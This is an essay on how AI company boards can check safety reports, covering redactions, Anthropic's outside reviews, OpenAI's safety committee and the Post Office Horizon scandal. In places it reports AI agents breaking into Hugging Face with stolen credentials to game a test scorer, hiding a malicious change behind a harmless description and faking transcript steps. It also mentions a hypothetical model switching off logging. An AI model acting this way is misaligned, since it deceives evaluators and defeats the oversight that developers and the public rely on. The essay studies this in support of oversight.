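Research on scientific papers suggests that a language model's summary of a report could overstate the report's conclusions. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people.

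The same error in a safety report might turn "the model left the logging program on in 50 runs" into "the model leaves the logging program on". Newer models may do better than those in the study. They could also help directors check a long report, for example by listing every sample size or every place where the summary overstates the data. A director could ask for that list before reading the summary, and the head of evaluations could check a few entries against the original results.

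## What happens when directors see only part of a document?

In its policy, Anthropic promises to send its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees but doesn't explicitly promise to send them to directors. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a right to the safety papers that the company's board receives, but not to papers that managers keep from that board. Companies often have good reasons to restrict a document, but the restriction can also keep it from directors. In 2016 the chair of Britain's Post Office followed legal advice to limit who saw a report on its faulty accounting software, and the full board never received a copy.

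### Three versions of one test result

Suppose a company runs 40 tests of its safeguards, eight on each of five products. The full report says that the safeguards failed three tests, all on the same product. A redacted version gives the three failures but blacks out the passage about the product. A summary says that the safeguards passed over 90% of the tests. All three are accurate, since the pass rate was 37 out of 40, or 92.5%.

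| Version | Questions its reader can ask |
| --- | --- |
| Full report | Why did this product fail three of its eight tests when the others passed all of theirs? What is different about it? Can we hold it back and release the other four? |
| Redacted report | What did the three failures have in common? How serious was the worst one? Who decided that I can't see the missing passage, and why? |
| Summary | How many tests were there? What happened in the ones that failed? Did you leave anything out? |

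If every test had been equally likely to fail, the chance of all three failures occurring in one product would have been only about 3% (5 × 56 / 9,880). A director with the full report can therefore suspect a fault in that product, which failed 37.5% of its tests. From the redacted version, a director would see an overall failure rate of 7.5% and might reasonably take it for a small weakness in everything the company sells.

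A director who receives a summary can still ask good questions but has little reason to, because the summary looks complete. In a redacted version, the black bars at least show that something is missing.

### Who decides, and can a director appeal?

Managers usually decide what counts as a trade secret, such as a training method that a competitor could copy. Trade secrecy is a fairly weak reason to withhold something from a director, who has a duty to protect the company's secrets, although it is stronger if the director has ties to a competitor. Withholding a training method can also keep directors from learning why a model behaves oddly.

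A director can appeal to the chair or the full board to see the rest of a document. Delaware law also lets directors inspect the company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to their role, and the Court of Chancery can enforce this right. Few directors would want to sue their own company, but managers know that they could. Anthropic's trustees don't have this right because they aren't directors, though the trust owns stock and could try to use the narrower inspection right that stockholders have.

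Security staff are likely to decide what could help an attacker. One example is the exact wording that gets a model past its safeguards, since every extra copy makes a leak more likely. Directors rarely need the wording itself, but they do need to know how often it works, how long it took to find and whether engineers have blocked it, all of which a company can safely tell them. However, a director who sees a black bar can't tell whether it covers only the wording. A board could let one technically qualified director read the passage in a secure room and tell the others whether it changes the conclusion.

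Legal privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential, even from people who are suing it. The general counsel usually decides how widely to share that advice. But the privilege belongs to the company, not to the general counsel or the chief executive, and Delaware courts normally treat directors as joint clients who can see advice the company receives while they serve. There are exceptions, such as when a director is already in open conflict with the company. Privilege doesn't protect the facts behind the advice, so a director who can't see a lawyer's memo about an incident can still ask for the engineers' logs.

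The government decides whether to classify information, and no chief executive or board can overrule it. To see classified material, a director needs a security clearance and an official reason. American rules for companies with classified contracts require certain senior people to hold clearances and let the board formally exclude other directors from the material. A director who is refused a clearance can usually appeal, but the appeal could take far longer than a decision about whether to release a model.

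This already matters for AI, because the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Suppose one of five directors has a clearance and learns of a bad result in such a test. That director can vote against releasing the model but can't explain why, and the other four have to decide how far to trust the objection. They could ask the agency for an unclassified answer to a narrow question, such as whether the result gives it any reason to want a delay.

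### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic lists four grounds for redacting its Risk Reports:

- complying with the law, including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other organisations
- protecting intellectual property, such as details of its models and how it trains them
- protecting public safety, by leaving out information that someone could use to cause harm
- protecting people's privacy

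The list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic could also redact legal advice. The company promises to keep redactions to a minimum. In the public version, it must disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share the unredacted report with all "regular-clearance" staff, apparently an internal category, not a government clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy requires Anthropic to share that report with at least 200 employees, while other regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information may be important to the risk assessment but so sensitive that fewer employees should see it, especially as the company grows.

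That is a sensible reason, since a secret that thousands of people know is hard to keep. But Anthropic also relies on employees who have read the full report to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Two hundred people can still do this if some of them are willing to disagree with management. The policy doesn't specify who chooses them. The minimum of 200 is fixed, so it would cover 10% of a company with 2,000 staff but only 4% of one with 5,000.

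Under Anthropic's promise to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must share "the underlying Risk Report" with both. This promise does not include the word "unredacted", which appears in the promise to the 200 employees.

The most natural reading is still that directors and trustees get the full report. Anthropic discusses redactions only for the public, for regular-clearance staff and, in rare cases, for outside reviewers. Models past Anthropic's automated-research threshold require outside review if the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that a report meets this description, so the trustees could require a review even if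 both officers disagreed. The board and the trust could hardly make that decision without the full text.

That test compares the public version with the full one. Nobody has a similar duty to check whether the directors' copy is complete. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding "unredacted" to its promise to the board and the trust, with an exception for anything the law forbids it to share.

### What can the chair of OpenAI's safety committee see?

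Because the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair can't be a director of the public benefit corporation (PBC), Zico Kolter would normally have no right to the PBC board's papers. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General gives him access to two kinds of information:

- everything that is "regularly shared" with the PBC's board, on any subject
- any additional information shared with that board that relates to the safety and security of AI

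The first part is useful because commercial papers can reveal pressure on safety. A regular sales report might show that managers have promised a model to a large customer by a certain date. But Kolter would be entitled to a one-off board paper about that customer only if it related to safety, and someone would have to decide whether it did.

Both parts cover only what the PBC's board receives. If engineers write a 150-page assessment and managers send the board only a two-page summary, paragraph 10 entitles Kolter only to the summary. Unless someone told the PBC's directors about the agents' message board in June 2026, Kolter had no right under this paragraph to hear about it.

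The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* quotes slightly different wording, under which Kolter receives "all director information regarding safety and security". This seems to have the same limit, because it would not cover information that no director has. Neither wording makes clear whether something the chief executive tells two directors by phone counts as shared with the board.

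Kolter has other ways to get information. Managers brief the SSC separately, and the committee can withhold its approval until it sees a full report. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum may also help, because it requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff help and access to research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC might use this to get an hour with the engineer who ran a test. But the paragraph describes services and resources rather than safety papers, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it doesn't cover a confidential report. All these routes work best when the committee already knows what to ask for.

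Paragraph 10 gives these rights only to the chair, Kolter. SSC members who also sit on the PBC's board get the board's papers as directors. Paul Christiano is only an observer on that board, so what he receives depends on the terms of his appointment. Paragraph 10 neither requires nor forbids Kolter to share papers with the rest of the committee, so members could vote on the same release after reading different documents.

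### The Post Office's secret review

The Post Office, which the British government owns, used accounting software called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. About 1,000 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Victims had received about £1.7 billion in compensation by September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

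In September 2015 the minister responsible, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, asked the company's incoming chair, Tim Parker, to look into the complaints. The Post Office hired Jonathan Swift, a senior barrister, to help him. Swift and a junior colleague sent Parker a draft in January 2016 and finished the report on 8 February.

Much of Swift's report was reassuring. He accepted that Horizon worked well for most users most of the time. But he also found that Fujitsu staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's agreement, contrary to what Fujitsu and the Post Office had told the public. The Post Office had heard that Fujitsu had done this only once since 2008, but nobody had checked. Swift thought wider use was unlikely but still recommended an investigation. He also recommended legal advice on whether some convictions were unsafe, and on whether the Post Office should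 tell people it had prosecuted that Fujitsu had this access.

In *First Witness Statement of Timothy Parker*, Parker (2024) told the public inquiry into the scandal that Jane MacLeod, the general counsel, advised him to limit who saw the report. She ordered four numbered copies, watermarked as confidential, for herself and three colleagues, and asked that nobody save the document.

| Who | What they received |
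| --- | --- |
| Tim Parker | The draft in January 2016, and the final report in February |
| Jane MacLeod and three colleagues | Numbered copies |
| The full board | No copy, as far as the records show; accounts of an oral briefing differ |
| The minister | A letter about the findings in March 2016 |
| The commission that investigates possible wrongful convictions | The report, in November 2017, after asking for it |
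| Subpostmasters suing the Post Office | Nothing during the case |
| The public | The report, in August 2022, after a freedom of information request |

### Did privilege justify keeping the report from the board?

MacLeod was concerned that the Post Office might lose privilege over the report if it gave the minister a copy, and that the public could then obtain it through a freedom of information request. That risk was real because the minister was outside the company, but it was a much weaker reason to keep the report from directors, who were responsible for the company that held the privilege. *The Swift Review* (2022), an academic working paper from the Post Office Scandal Project, concludes that if MacLeod did advise Parker not to show the board the report, her advice was probably either wrong or affected by a conflict of interest.

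The Post Office might even have been able to let officials read Swift's report in 2016 under an agreement preserving privilege. UKGI (2025), the body that looks after the government's stake in the company, used legal advice shared under such an agreement in its own internal review. An agreement wouldn't necessarily have settled the freedom of information problem, though.

MacLeod remembers events differently from Parker. In her statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), she recalled that Ken McCall, the senior independent director, asked at a board meeting whether directors would hear the findings. She believes she then briefed the board orally and told directors they could have the full report on request. She had seen no minutes of this, and Parker had seen nothing to suggest that the board received the report or any substantial update. If MacLeod is right, the directors apparently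 didn't ask for a report they had been offered, but on Parker's account they may not have known there was much to ask for.

The chief executive's speaking notes for the board meeting of 22 January 2016 suggest that the news may have sounded mild. They mention "a limited number of recommendations", which the Post Office would follow where possible to show its high standards. They don't mention Fujitsu's access to branch accounts.

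Parker's letter to the minister also made a broader claim than Swift had proposed in his report. Swift had proposed telling her that his review had found no evidence that the known bugs caused losses to subpostmasters, apart from those who had reported the problem. In the final letter, Parker left out the exception and wrote that no evidence had emerged of a technical fault leading the Post Office to hold a postmaster wrongly responsible for a loss. MacLeod could not remember who had changed the wording or why. The minister could not have noticed the change because she did not have the report.

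### What followed

In April 2016 lawyers for the subpostmasters told the Post Office that their clients planned to sue. A paper for the board's meeting on 24 May said the claim contained nothing "new or surprising" and asked directors only to note it. A director who had read Swift's report could have asked whether Fujitsu's access might help the subpostmasters win and whether anyone had finished checking how often Fujitsu had used it.

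The following month the Post Office's barrister strongly advised the company to stop work on Swift's recommendations in its existing form. The barrister said the company could continue any work the lawsuit required, supervised only by its legal team, so that it had the best chance of keeping the results privileged. Lawyers defending the company therefore took over an investigation into whether its critics were right.

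According to the Post Office Scandal Project, the Post Office defended the case until 2019 partly by arguing that nobody could secretly alter branch accounts remotely. Post Office Scandal's *Secret 2016 Post Office Chairman's Report Not Shared With PO Board* (2022), by a journalist who has followed the case, quotes the subpostmasters' barrister as saying he would have wanted to show the court Swift's report. Their solicitor thought greater openness could have spared them the trial. He represented one side, but it is easy to see why the report would have helped his clients.

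It is harder to say what the full board would have done. The convictions had already happened by 2016. Parker read the whole report without concluding that Horizon had a fundamental problem, and other directors might have agreed with him. But more people could have asked awkward questions, including McCall, who later raised the matter with the government's representative on the board. In October 2020 the top civil servant at the business department wrote to Parker that it had been "a mistake" not to let the whole board see and discuss the findings. BBC News' *Ex-Post Office chair denies hiding key Horizon report* reports that Parker told the inquiry he had followed the lawyers' advice, and called the episode one of his regrets.

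MacLeod also regrets not asking for specific advice on whether the Post Office could have released the report with only the privileged parts removed. She thought Parker should decide whether to claim privilege because the review was his, while Parker relied on her advice about how to protect it.

An AI developer that hires lawyers to investigate an incident could easily end up in the same position. Its board could prevent this by agreeing, before the investigation starts, that every independent director will receive the full report. The general counsel could still restrict what goes to people outside the company, and could ask the board to exclude a director with a conflict of interest.

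## How can directors check what management tells them?

A director can receive a full safety report and still not know whether the tests behind it were sound. In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic's trustees can now request more reviews like this, although directors may have to discuss a report before the reviewer has commented on it. OpenAI let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response.

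### What would an internal auditor do?

Internal audit is a team inside a company that checks whether its controls work. It reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Schuett argues that AI developers need an internal audit team. He draws on a model common in banking, in which the people who build a product manage its risks, risk specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. The head of internal audit tells directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is.

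In the hypothetical case of the model that switched off its logging program, directors read only that the current version did not show the problem. An internal auditor could open the test records, find that the repeat test had just 50 runs, and tell the audit committee without going through the chief executive.

Schuett suggests several other jobs for the team. It could examine how a developer chooses which abilities to test for, and find out what other developers test. It could use early results to predict later ones, which would help show how reliable laboratory results are. Auditors could attend meetings where staff interpret results, and question any interpretation that seems too convenient. They could check security by hiring outsiders to try to break in.

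Directors could also have an auditor check whether the company keeps to its own safety framework. Pausing a release is expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that their safeguards are good enough. An auditor who attends meetings, interviews staff and reads documents has some chance of noticing if that incentive has swayed their judgment.

Schuett also thinks internal audit could receive concerns from staff, though he notes that this isn't one of its usual roles. An engineer might trust auditors more than managers because auditors don't answer to management, and could show them secret material without sending it outside the company.

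### What could internal audit miss?

Auditors can delay a model's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be good for society and perhaps for the company, but executives may disagree, and they often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent.

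The quality of an audit also depends on the auditor's skills. Few people know both AI and auditing, and when Schuett wrote there was no established method for auditing the safety of advanced models. An auditor without technical skills could confirm that a team had run a test as planned without asking whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

Adding more checkers can leave directors worse informed, because a board that gets separate reports from auditors, compliance staff and outside evaluators may stop reading them carefully. Schuett recommends combining the reports where appropriate. But whoever writes the combined report could easily downplay a disagreement between two checkers that directors needed to know about.

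The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, where researchers have linked it to stronger controls and less fraud. But well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, and the studies of banks' risk officers have a similar problem. Schuett writes that it is difficult to tell what an internal audit team would have changed in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023.

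### Do any AI developers have one?

When Schuett wrote in 2024, no leading developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and companies might have used another name for it. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve developers 0% for involving internal audit. The other five had something relevant in writing, but the study graded what companies had promised, so a good score wouldn't show that they actually had internal auditors.

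Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does part of this checking by looking for weaknesses in the company's own safety arguments. In early 2026, it reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention the team or give it a way to report to the board. In the policy, Anthropic promises to review its implementation regularly, but doesn't specify who does the review or who sees the result.

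OpenAI would have to decide whom such auditors reported to. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware require its public benefit corporation (PBC) to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), however, belongs to the nonprofit. If the auditors reported only to the PBC's committee, the SSC might not hear about a fault they found in a safety test.

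The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team makes the question more pressing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a reasonable argument for moving risk specialists into the teams that build the systems. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and specialists who sit beside the engineers understand the models better. But those specialists may end up working for the managers whose products they assess, and directors would then have a greater need for an auditor independent of those managers.

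### How do developers score on governance?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The median score on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%.

A company that copied the best governance practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 75%, which is 55 percentage points above the median. This gap was the largest among the study's four areas. One explanation in the study is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but still have to invent many methods for analysing AI risk. If so, governance should be among the easier things for a developer to improve.

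The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail.

The scores in this area need careful reading. G42, for example, received half marks for reporting to a "board" of managers. The study measured whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. It also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so the scores don't reflect the outside review rules Anthropic introduced in 2026.

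### When does Anthropic need an outside reviewer?

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a Risk Report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. Anthropic has written that the threshold should count as met, so whether a review is required is now likely to depend on the redactions.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have the right to request a review without waiting for either condition. The review can cover all or part of a report and can be public or private. According to thezvi, the trustees had not requested one for the August 2026 report. He thinks they should do so next time at the latest.

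Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval. The trustees can therefore reject a reviewer they consider too friendly. They have no stated right to nominate their own, though they could presumably keep refusing until Anthropic proposed someone they liked.

The policy also restricts conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not have a family or romantic relationship, or share a home, with anyone at Anthropic. The reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic shouldn't pick a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with companies like itself.

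These rules are stricter than the usual promise to avoid conflicts of interest, but they do not cover friendship or past employment. Such ties are common in a field as small as AI safety, and a former colleague could be much less critical than a stranger who owned a few shares.

### Why directors may read the report first

Anthropic sends a report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. In the imaginary calendar for 2027, directors received the spring report on 22 March. A reviewer might get it on 29 March and comment on 28 April, 37 days after the directors received it. If the board met on 15 April, directors would have the staff's criticisms but not yet the reviewer's.

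Suppose a board meets every 91 days and a report is equally likely to arrive at any point between meetings. If comments on the report arrive 37 days later, the chance that the board meets before then is 37 in 91, or about 41%. The real chance is probably higher, because managers tend to finish reports in time for a meeting.

The timing of outside review matters most when Anthropic relies on marginal risk and needs the board and the trust to approve the report. The policy allows them to approve it before the outside reviewer has commented. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later. In the meantime, directors and trustees could refuse to vote on such a report until they have the reviewer's comments.

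Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. A biologist can then review the part on biological weapons and a security expert another part. But this could weaken the review. A reviewer who sees only one section can't notice that it contradicts another, so someone should still read the whole report.

### What have the reviews disputed?

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two earlier models posed a very low risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR published a review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and the stress-testing team's draft review, and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also sent METR a revised version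 of the report before the review came out, so the public could see a separate opinion on each version.

The May review contained the clearest disagreement. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and people answering similar surveys had often misjudged what AI could do. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

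A small survey can miss a minority view. If 10% of a company's researchers thought a model could do their job, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time (0.9^20). A director who read that nobody in the survey held this view might think the question settled.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a danger short of full automation. A model that greatly sped up AI research could contribute to the same risk while people were still doing much of the work.

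METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic hadn't shown it. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that, since the model's release, nobody had publicly reported it automating an important field of research. The people deciding whether to release the model could not have had that second piece of evidence.

Anthropic responded to METR's initial assessment by preparing changes to its Risk Report. METR's updated assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. Without such reviews, directors would have to take much of a Risk Report on trust because, as GovAI notes, these reports still rely largely on self-reporting by the company.

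### The yearly review of procedure

Anthropic also commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review doesn't judge outcomes. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its February report on time, collected criticism from staff and sent it to the board and the trust. Anthropic could pass every check even though METR thought the report's evidence was too weak.

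The procedural review is still useful because someone with access to the records can check whether directors received the staff's feedback. However, the policy doesn't guarantee that directors or the public will see the result. A board that gets a clean procedural review also shouldn't read it as an opinion that the models are safe.

### What METR could check at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the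 records dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of a break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To test the larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

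| Subject | What METR could examine | What it could not settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The main message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Whether agents had altered messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, which METR thought unlikely |
| What each agent did | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning | Whether any agent had edited its records undetected; about 7% of transcripts contained some faked steps |
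| The main model in the attack | Its transcripts | How it would behave in new experiments, because OpenAI had deactivated it |
| OpenAI's staff | Long conversations with nine researchers | How well OpenAI ran its own investigation, which was out of scope |
| OpenAI's technical report | Nothing before publication | Whether the report's claims were accurate |

METR had so much material that it relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code under a harmless description, and the model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have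 noticed a lie.

### Did the outsiders find more than OpenAI?

METR's findings changed the explanation of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported in July that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to a test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

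The difference matters to a board because it affects how the company can respond. If the agents were trying to get the answers, the company could protect the answers better. METR's explanation suggests a wider problem, that models put great effort into deceiving whoever judges their work when a task appears impossible to them.

Fortune reported that the outside report was also longer, at 91 pages to OpenAI's 37. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the company used the outsiders' findings in its own analysis, so comparing the two reports would understate what the outsiders added.

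OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the basic scope and terms. METR stated that the report noted any removals that were important to its conclusions. It also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

Some readers thought these terms too restrictive. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one person argued that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI could refuse METR access next time, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates air crashes. Another thought the report had limits but was much better than having only OpenAI's account. Both points are fair, and METR's openness about its terms makes it easier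 to decide how much weight its findings deserve.

METR's investigation did little to answer questions about OpenAI's managers. It did not examine why staff let the tests continue in June or when anyone told the SSC. OpenAI said the SSC oversaw the company's own review, but it is unclear whether the committee helped set METR's scope or received the fuller private report that METR gave the company. To check on managers, the committee could have hired investigators itself and asked them to start with the warning signs in May.

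### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator who already works inside a company doesn't have to negotiate access after something goes wrong, and would know which records to ask for. METR needed three visits to get a reasonably complete set of records. But an evaluator who spends a year beside the engineers may come to see problems as they do.

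Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy predates the pledge and contains no rule about embedded evaluators, so it gives directors and trustees no right to hear from them. It is also unclear whether evaluators at OpenAI would report to the SSC. If they report only to managers, directors will get their findings through management, as they do everything else. Each company could fix this by letting the evaluators meet a board committee without asking anyone's permission.

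### Who helps the SSC?

Directors need time and help to use any of these checks. Three people from METR spent up to six working days each at OpenAI, or 18 days in total, to study roughly one week of activity. If five part-time directors on a committee each gave two days a month, the same work would take almost two months and leave them no time for anything else.

Under paragraph 13 of OpenAI's memorandum with California, the nonprofit could ask for staff to help the SSC. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of such staff, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money and run its general operations. In September 2026, the nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own.

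OpenAI's nonprofit can probably afford a large team of analysts, which would cost very little compared with its stake in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain puts that stake at close to $200 billion. The group wants OpenAI to publish figures for the committee's funding, staff and access to technology, so that outsiders can see whether these grow.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI has answered this criticism. SecurityBrief also reports that the SSC gets regular briefings on new security controls, but these come from the people the committee oversees. Two or three technical staff who worked only for the SSC could read the full test results beforehand and tell members what to ask. Paul Christiano's arrival gives the committee more expertise, but he can't do all of that reading himself.

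### Six questions for a safety report

A director doesn't need to be an engineer to ask for evidence like this:

1. Which version of the model did you test, and what has changed since? The answer should include the date of each important test, a list of later changes to the model or its safeguards, and the results of any tests that staff repeated.
2. How many times did you run the test, and how common a problem could it have missed? The director needs the number of runs and failures, not just a percentage. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs independently in 3% of runs, engineers need at least 99 runs (0.97^99 ≈ 0.05).
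3. Who chose the examples in this report? Someone outside the team could pick cases at random from the original records and check whether the report describes them fairly, much as METR traced its 100 messages.
4. Who disagreed with the conclusion, and why? The best evidence is the critics' objections in their own words, with the authors' replies. If there are none, the director could ask to speak privately to someone who ran the tests.
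5. What did the outside reviewers not see? Their written terms should show which dates and systems they could examine, who paid them, and whether the company could edit their report.
6. What result would have made you recommend a delay? A convincing answer is a limit that managers wrote down before the test, with the date they set it. If they chose it after seeing the results, the director should ask what limit they had in mind beforehand.

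## Does formal independence produce effective scrutiny?

Directors with no ties to a company are freer to ask hard questions, but its chief executive may tell them less for that reason. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its powers. Its chair testified that it twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, but OpenAI has not said how many models the committee reviewed. No public account appears to describe the committee taking part in the training pauses of August and September 2026 or in the decision to hold back the model GPT-6.1 Astra.

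### Why might a chief executive tell a tough board less?

Boards both advise and monitor chief executives. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that these jobs can conflict. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the same information helps directors overrule the chief executive's plans. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that receives more information.

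In a working-paper version of the article, Adams and Ferreira (2005) set out the argument as a mathematical model with four steps.

1. Stockholders choose how independent the board will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. More independent directors find it less costly to oppose the chief executive.
2. The company has to choose a project. The chief executive learns which group of projects is worth considering. Directors sometimes learn this for themselves, but otherwise they know only if the chief executive tells them.
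3. Directors have time to study one group of projects. If they know the right group, they find out which project in it is best for stockholders. They also decide how hard to monitor.
4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board chooses the project. If it fails, the chief executive chooses, after hearing the board's advice.

The chief executive wants a slightly different project from the one that is best for stockholders, and also values being in control for its own sake. Directors who know which project is best have more to gain from taking control, so they monitor harder than directors who would be guessing. The chief executive foresees this and shares the information only if

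V − v ≥ I × v × (b − v)

V is the uncertainty about the best project (measured as a variance) when the board gives no informed advice, and v is the uncertainty that remains when it does. I is the board's independence, and b is how much the chief executive values control. The left side is the benefit of better advice. On the right side, I × v is the extra chance that an informed board takes over the decision, and b − v is what the chief executive would lose if it did.

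In the model, independence affects only the chief executive's loss from sharing information, so raising it makes sharing less attractive without improving the board's advice. Suppose V is 0.083, v is 0.016 and b is 6, in the model's own units. The benefit of sharing is then 0.067. If the board's independence is 0.5, the loss is about 0.048 and the chief executive shares the information. A fully independent board raises the loss to about 0.096, and the chief executive withholds it. The chief executive stops sharing when independence reaches about 0.7.

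In Adams and Ferreira's analysis, whether a friendly board is best depends on how much the chief executive cares about control. If the chief executive cares little, stockholders can have a fully independent board and still get the information. If control matters more, they may want to reduce the board's independence just enough for the chief executive to keep sharing information. If it matters a great deal, getting the information would require a board so weak that stockholders may prefer a fully independent one that hears nothing from the chief executive.

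### When does the argument fail?

The argument for friendly boards is weakest when directors have their own sources of information. A friendly board is the best choice for fewer companies as it becomes less likely that only the chief executive knows the facts. Adams and Ferreira warn that more independence alone won't improve governance unless directors also get better access to information. Internal auditors and private meetings with staff would therefore be more useful to a tough board than to a friendly one.

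OpenAI may be about to create such a source. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it.

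thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees. The terms he quotes cover what Apollo may tell the public. For the SSC, it matters more whether Apollo may tell its members what employees said in conversation, without first asking managers.

The model also assumes that directors can't punish a chief executive for keeping quiet, because they often don't know what information they need. A rule that names a particular document weakens this assumption. If Anthropic's directors received a Risk Report without the staff's feedback, they would know it was missing.

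The model also assumes that the chief executive always knows the important facts. In July 2026, the OpenAI leaders dealing with the damaged software service didn't know what the agents' message board meant, so a friendlier board of directors would have learned nothing more from them. The model explains why managers might hide what they know, but much of what went wrong at OpenAI that summer happened before the information reached senior managers.

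Adams and Ferreira judge boards by what they do for stockholders. A friendly board might choose better projects on average and still allow the release of an AI model that endangers people who own no shares. Their argument for friendly boards therefore applies less strongly to a committee whose job is to protect the public.

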